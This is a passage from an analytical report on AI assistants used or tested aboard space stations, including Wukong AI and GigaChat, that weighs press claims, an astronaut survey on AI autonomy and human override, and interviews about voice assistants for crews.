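A cargo ship delivered Wukong AI to China's Tiangong space station in July 2025. China Daily (2025), citing the China Astronaut Research and Training Center, describes Wukong as a language model with a knowledge base for crewed missions. One module runs on the station to help with immediate problems, while another on the ground does deeper analysis, according to BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions*. With a long communication delay, only the onboard module could give a crew a quick answer.

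BOOM also says that Wukong AI supported a spacewalk of six and a half hours, but this support could range from finding a document to advising an astronaut outside the station. Mezha reports more specifically that the system gave the crew links and instructions that helped them organise their work. Much of the press coverage repeats Chinese state sources. For example, *China's space station taikonauts now have an AI assistant* (Mukherjee, 2025) relays the news agency Xinhua. Agreement between such reports is therefore not independent confirmation, and they do not establish how often Wukong AI was wrong or whether a checklist would have worked as well.

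The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, sent GigaChat, a language model from the bank Sber, to the ISS on 27 November 2025. It runs on a laptop that serves three tablets, and cosmonauts dictate notes for it to process, according to TASS's *GigaChat at ISS to be integrated in notebook* (2025). Unlike CIMON, it works without computers on the ground. In April 2026, cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov said it was keeping records of communication sessions, drafting messages to Earth and preparing reports (Mail.ru's *ИИ впервые в космосе*). www1.ru's *Russian neural network GigaChat successfully operates on the ISS* (2026) reported that the model was still being adapted to recognise speech on the station.

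Roscosmos had announced more than this before the launch. Its head, Dmitry Bakanov, said GigaChat would act as a decision support system for the astronaut, according to www1.ru's *GigaChat to Fly to the ISS* (2025), whose headline also mentioned health monitoring. Less than two months after the launch, he said GigaChat made experiments about 20% simpler. TASS's *Баканов* reports the figure but not how it was obtained, so it could refer to time, the number of steps or a general impression.

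Bakanov's deputy, Sergei Krikalev, was more cautious in July 2026, calling the work a test programme and "rather a scientific experiment" in preparing reports (TASS's *Крикалев рассказал о помощи ИИ космонавтам при написании отчетов на МКС*). That November, Roscosmos said it planned to give GigaChat more tasks, but Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026) described its current use as preparing and processing crew reports. Roscosmos also expects its future space station to be highly automated, according to Vedomosti's *«Роскосмос» расширит применение искусственного интеллекта на МКС* (2026).

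### Writing reports and advising on hazards

The trials differ mainly in what the tools did and what anyone measured.

| Trial | Reported use | Authority | Published measurement | Aim or claim without published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's water analyser trial | Scheduling, monitoring, diagnosis | Recommended to the crew, who advised the ground | Accuracy of software and crew | Extension to other systems |
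| CIMON and CIMON-2 | Conversation, help with experiments | None reported over station systems | None reported | Less stress for the crew |
| Wukong AI | Links and instructions for organising work | None reported over station systems | None reported | Navigation and tactical planning |
| GigaChat | Records, messages and reports | None reported over station systems | A 20% figure without a method | Decision support, health monitoring |

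In these accounts, the language models looked up information or wrote text. None advised a crew on a hazardous choice, such as whether to vent a tank or enter a module that might contain ammonia. The NASA trial came closest, but it concerned a measuring instrument, and experts on the ground checked the results. NASA's medical assistant would give advice that could do more harm if wrong, but it was still being tested on Earth.

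Good results with reports would be little evidence of how reliable an assistant's advice is in hazardous situations. A cosmonaut can correct a dictated note before sending it, knowing what it should contain. An astronaut who asks which valve is leaking doesn't know the answer, and may learn that the advice was wrong only after closing the valve.

Mistakes in paperwork can still affect safety. If an assistant retrieves the procedure for an older version of a pump, the crew could damage the pump even if they follow the procedure correctly. If it shortens a dictated note and drops a remark about an odd smell, controllers lose evidence they may need a week later. The ammonia prototype avoids this loss by storing the crew's own words beside the software's interpretation. A report-writing tool could likewise keep the original recording.

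### A survey of astronauts and analog astronauts

Anderson's thesis also includes a survey of what potential users want from such tools. In June and July 2025, the survey went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions. Of these 123 people, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen were analog astronauts, and only eight had flown in space.

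Respondents answered questions about four situations: managing life support, routine checks, a failed carbon dioxide scrubber with a working backup, and a micrometeorite hole leaking air. Their answers broadly favour the conservative principle.

- *Role.* Nobody preferred fully autonomous AI for decisions. Sixteen chose collaboration and 14 chose human decisions with AI as a tool, so some evidently chose both.
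- *Level of control.* The most popular choice was an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision, though preferences varied between situations.
- *Reliability.* Respondents wanted more of it as the situations became more severe. In one, 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors.
- *Transparency.* Up to 84% wanted fully explainable decisions.
- *Override.* Nearly all wanted a human to be able to override the AI at all times.
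- *Involvement.* All wanted to take part in developing and training any AI they would fly with.

Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample. The respondents volunteered, and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. The finding that nobody favoured full autonomy is also not decisive, because even if 11 of the 123 people favoured it, a random group of 27 would include none of them more than one time in 20.

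The answers about reliability show how hard it is to express a safety requirement as a percentage. An assistant that handles 40 requests a day and is right 99% of the time makes a mistake every two or three days. That error rate might be acceptable for finding documents but not for choosing drug doses.

Nearly all respondents wanted the crew to be able to override the software, but software that acts first and lets the crew stop it (management by exception) can meet that demand without seeking approval in advance. The survey therefore supports NASA's existing override rule more clearly than a rule that every irreversible action must wait for consent. Most respondents were uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without human involvement, which favours consent but does not settle what the software should do if nobody responds.

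The written comments showed a wider range of views than the percentages did. One respondent said current AI tells confident lies, and that a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight. Another would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. A third said some autonomous technologies that people had once feared were now safer without human intervention.

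One respondent asked, "What if the micrometeorite pierces the server and all of its backups?" The same accident could cause an emergency and destroy the AI meant to help with it, so the crew would need a procedure that works without AI. Another respondent wanted the flight version frozen so that it always matched the copy on the ground, which engineers could use for simulations. However, a frozen assistant would keep its known faults until somebody approved an update.

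### Interviews with astronauts and spaceflight experts

In a study published in 2025, Bensch and colleagues interviewed three astronauts and 12 engineers, instructors and scientists about voice assistants. The astronauts had spent about 900 days in space between them. The interviews took place at the European Astronaut Centre and lasted about 30 minutes each. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and then agreed on four themes.

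*Flexibility* meant adapting to the task and the person. An instructor suggested that an assistant could remember which step an astronaut had struggled with in training and show a video of them performing it. People disagreed about the assistant's personality. Some would welcome jokes or a voice that responded to their mood, while others found imitation of human feelings creepy. In an emergency, most wanted a neutral assistant that gave precise answers.

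The strongest criticism of existing tools was about reliability. One engineer said everything the team had tried so far had worked very poorly, and another wanted an assistant to work "ten times out of ten". An instructor would first use an assistant for supporting tasks and keep it out of critical ones, such as spacewalks, until its answers were reliable.

*Offline availability* mattered because a crew on Mars or the far side of the Moon may have no contact with Earth. One astronaut wanted local control even over what appeared in the helmet visor. But another instructor saw no advantage in using an assistant during a spacewalk from the ISS, because the crew can talk to someone on the ground whom they know and have trained with. In that setting, an assistant would only add a risk of miscommunication.

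*Multimodality* meant combining speech with pictures or text. One scientist preferred talking to reading. An astronaut warned that people can lose situation awareness while waiting for a spoken answer, and an engineer wanted the next three steps of a procedure displayed.

These wishes can conflict. An assistant that rearranges a procedure for each astronaut is more flexible but harder to predict and test. Bensch and colleagues recommend letting astronauts adjust the assistant themselves and override any automatic suggestions. They also recommend combining a language model with a structured database so that the crew can see where an answer came from. The interviews support the need for such a tool, but do not yet show that this solution works. The team plans to test it in CORE, an assistant they are developing.

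### What preferences can show

Astronauts' opinions are good evidence about whether a crew would accept a tool. Astronauts who have seen several voice assistants fail may leave the next one switched off, however accurate it is. Their experience also helps designers find hazards, such as losing the server or waiting for a spoken answer at a dangerous moment. A single useful comment is enough to justify a design change.

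Preferences are much weaker evidence about which display would improve decisions. Respondents wanted explanations, and Bensch and colleagues recommend that assistants also show confidence ratings. The laboratory results were mixed for explanations and poor for confidence ratings, so designers should treat both as ideas to test.

A survey also cannot establish whether human approval makes a mission safer. That depends on the quantities in the approval model, such as how often the crew catches wrong advice, and a survey of opinions does not measure them. Anderson acknowledges that the survey measured perceptions and preferences, not how AI fails in operation.

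Trials like the one with the water analyser could supply the missing numbers, because they record the software's advice, the crew's response and the true cause, but so far they have supplied very few. Frank and colleagues describe the crew's response to only one wrong diagnosis, and in that case the crew repeated the software's advice.
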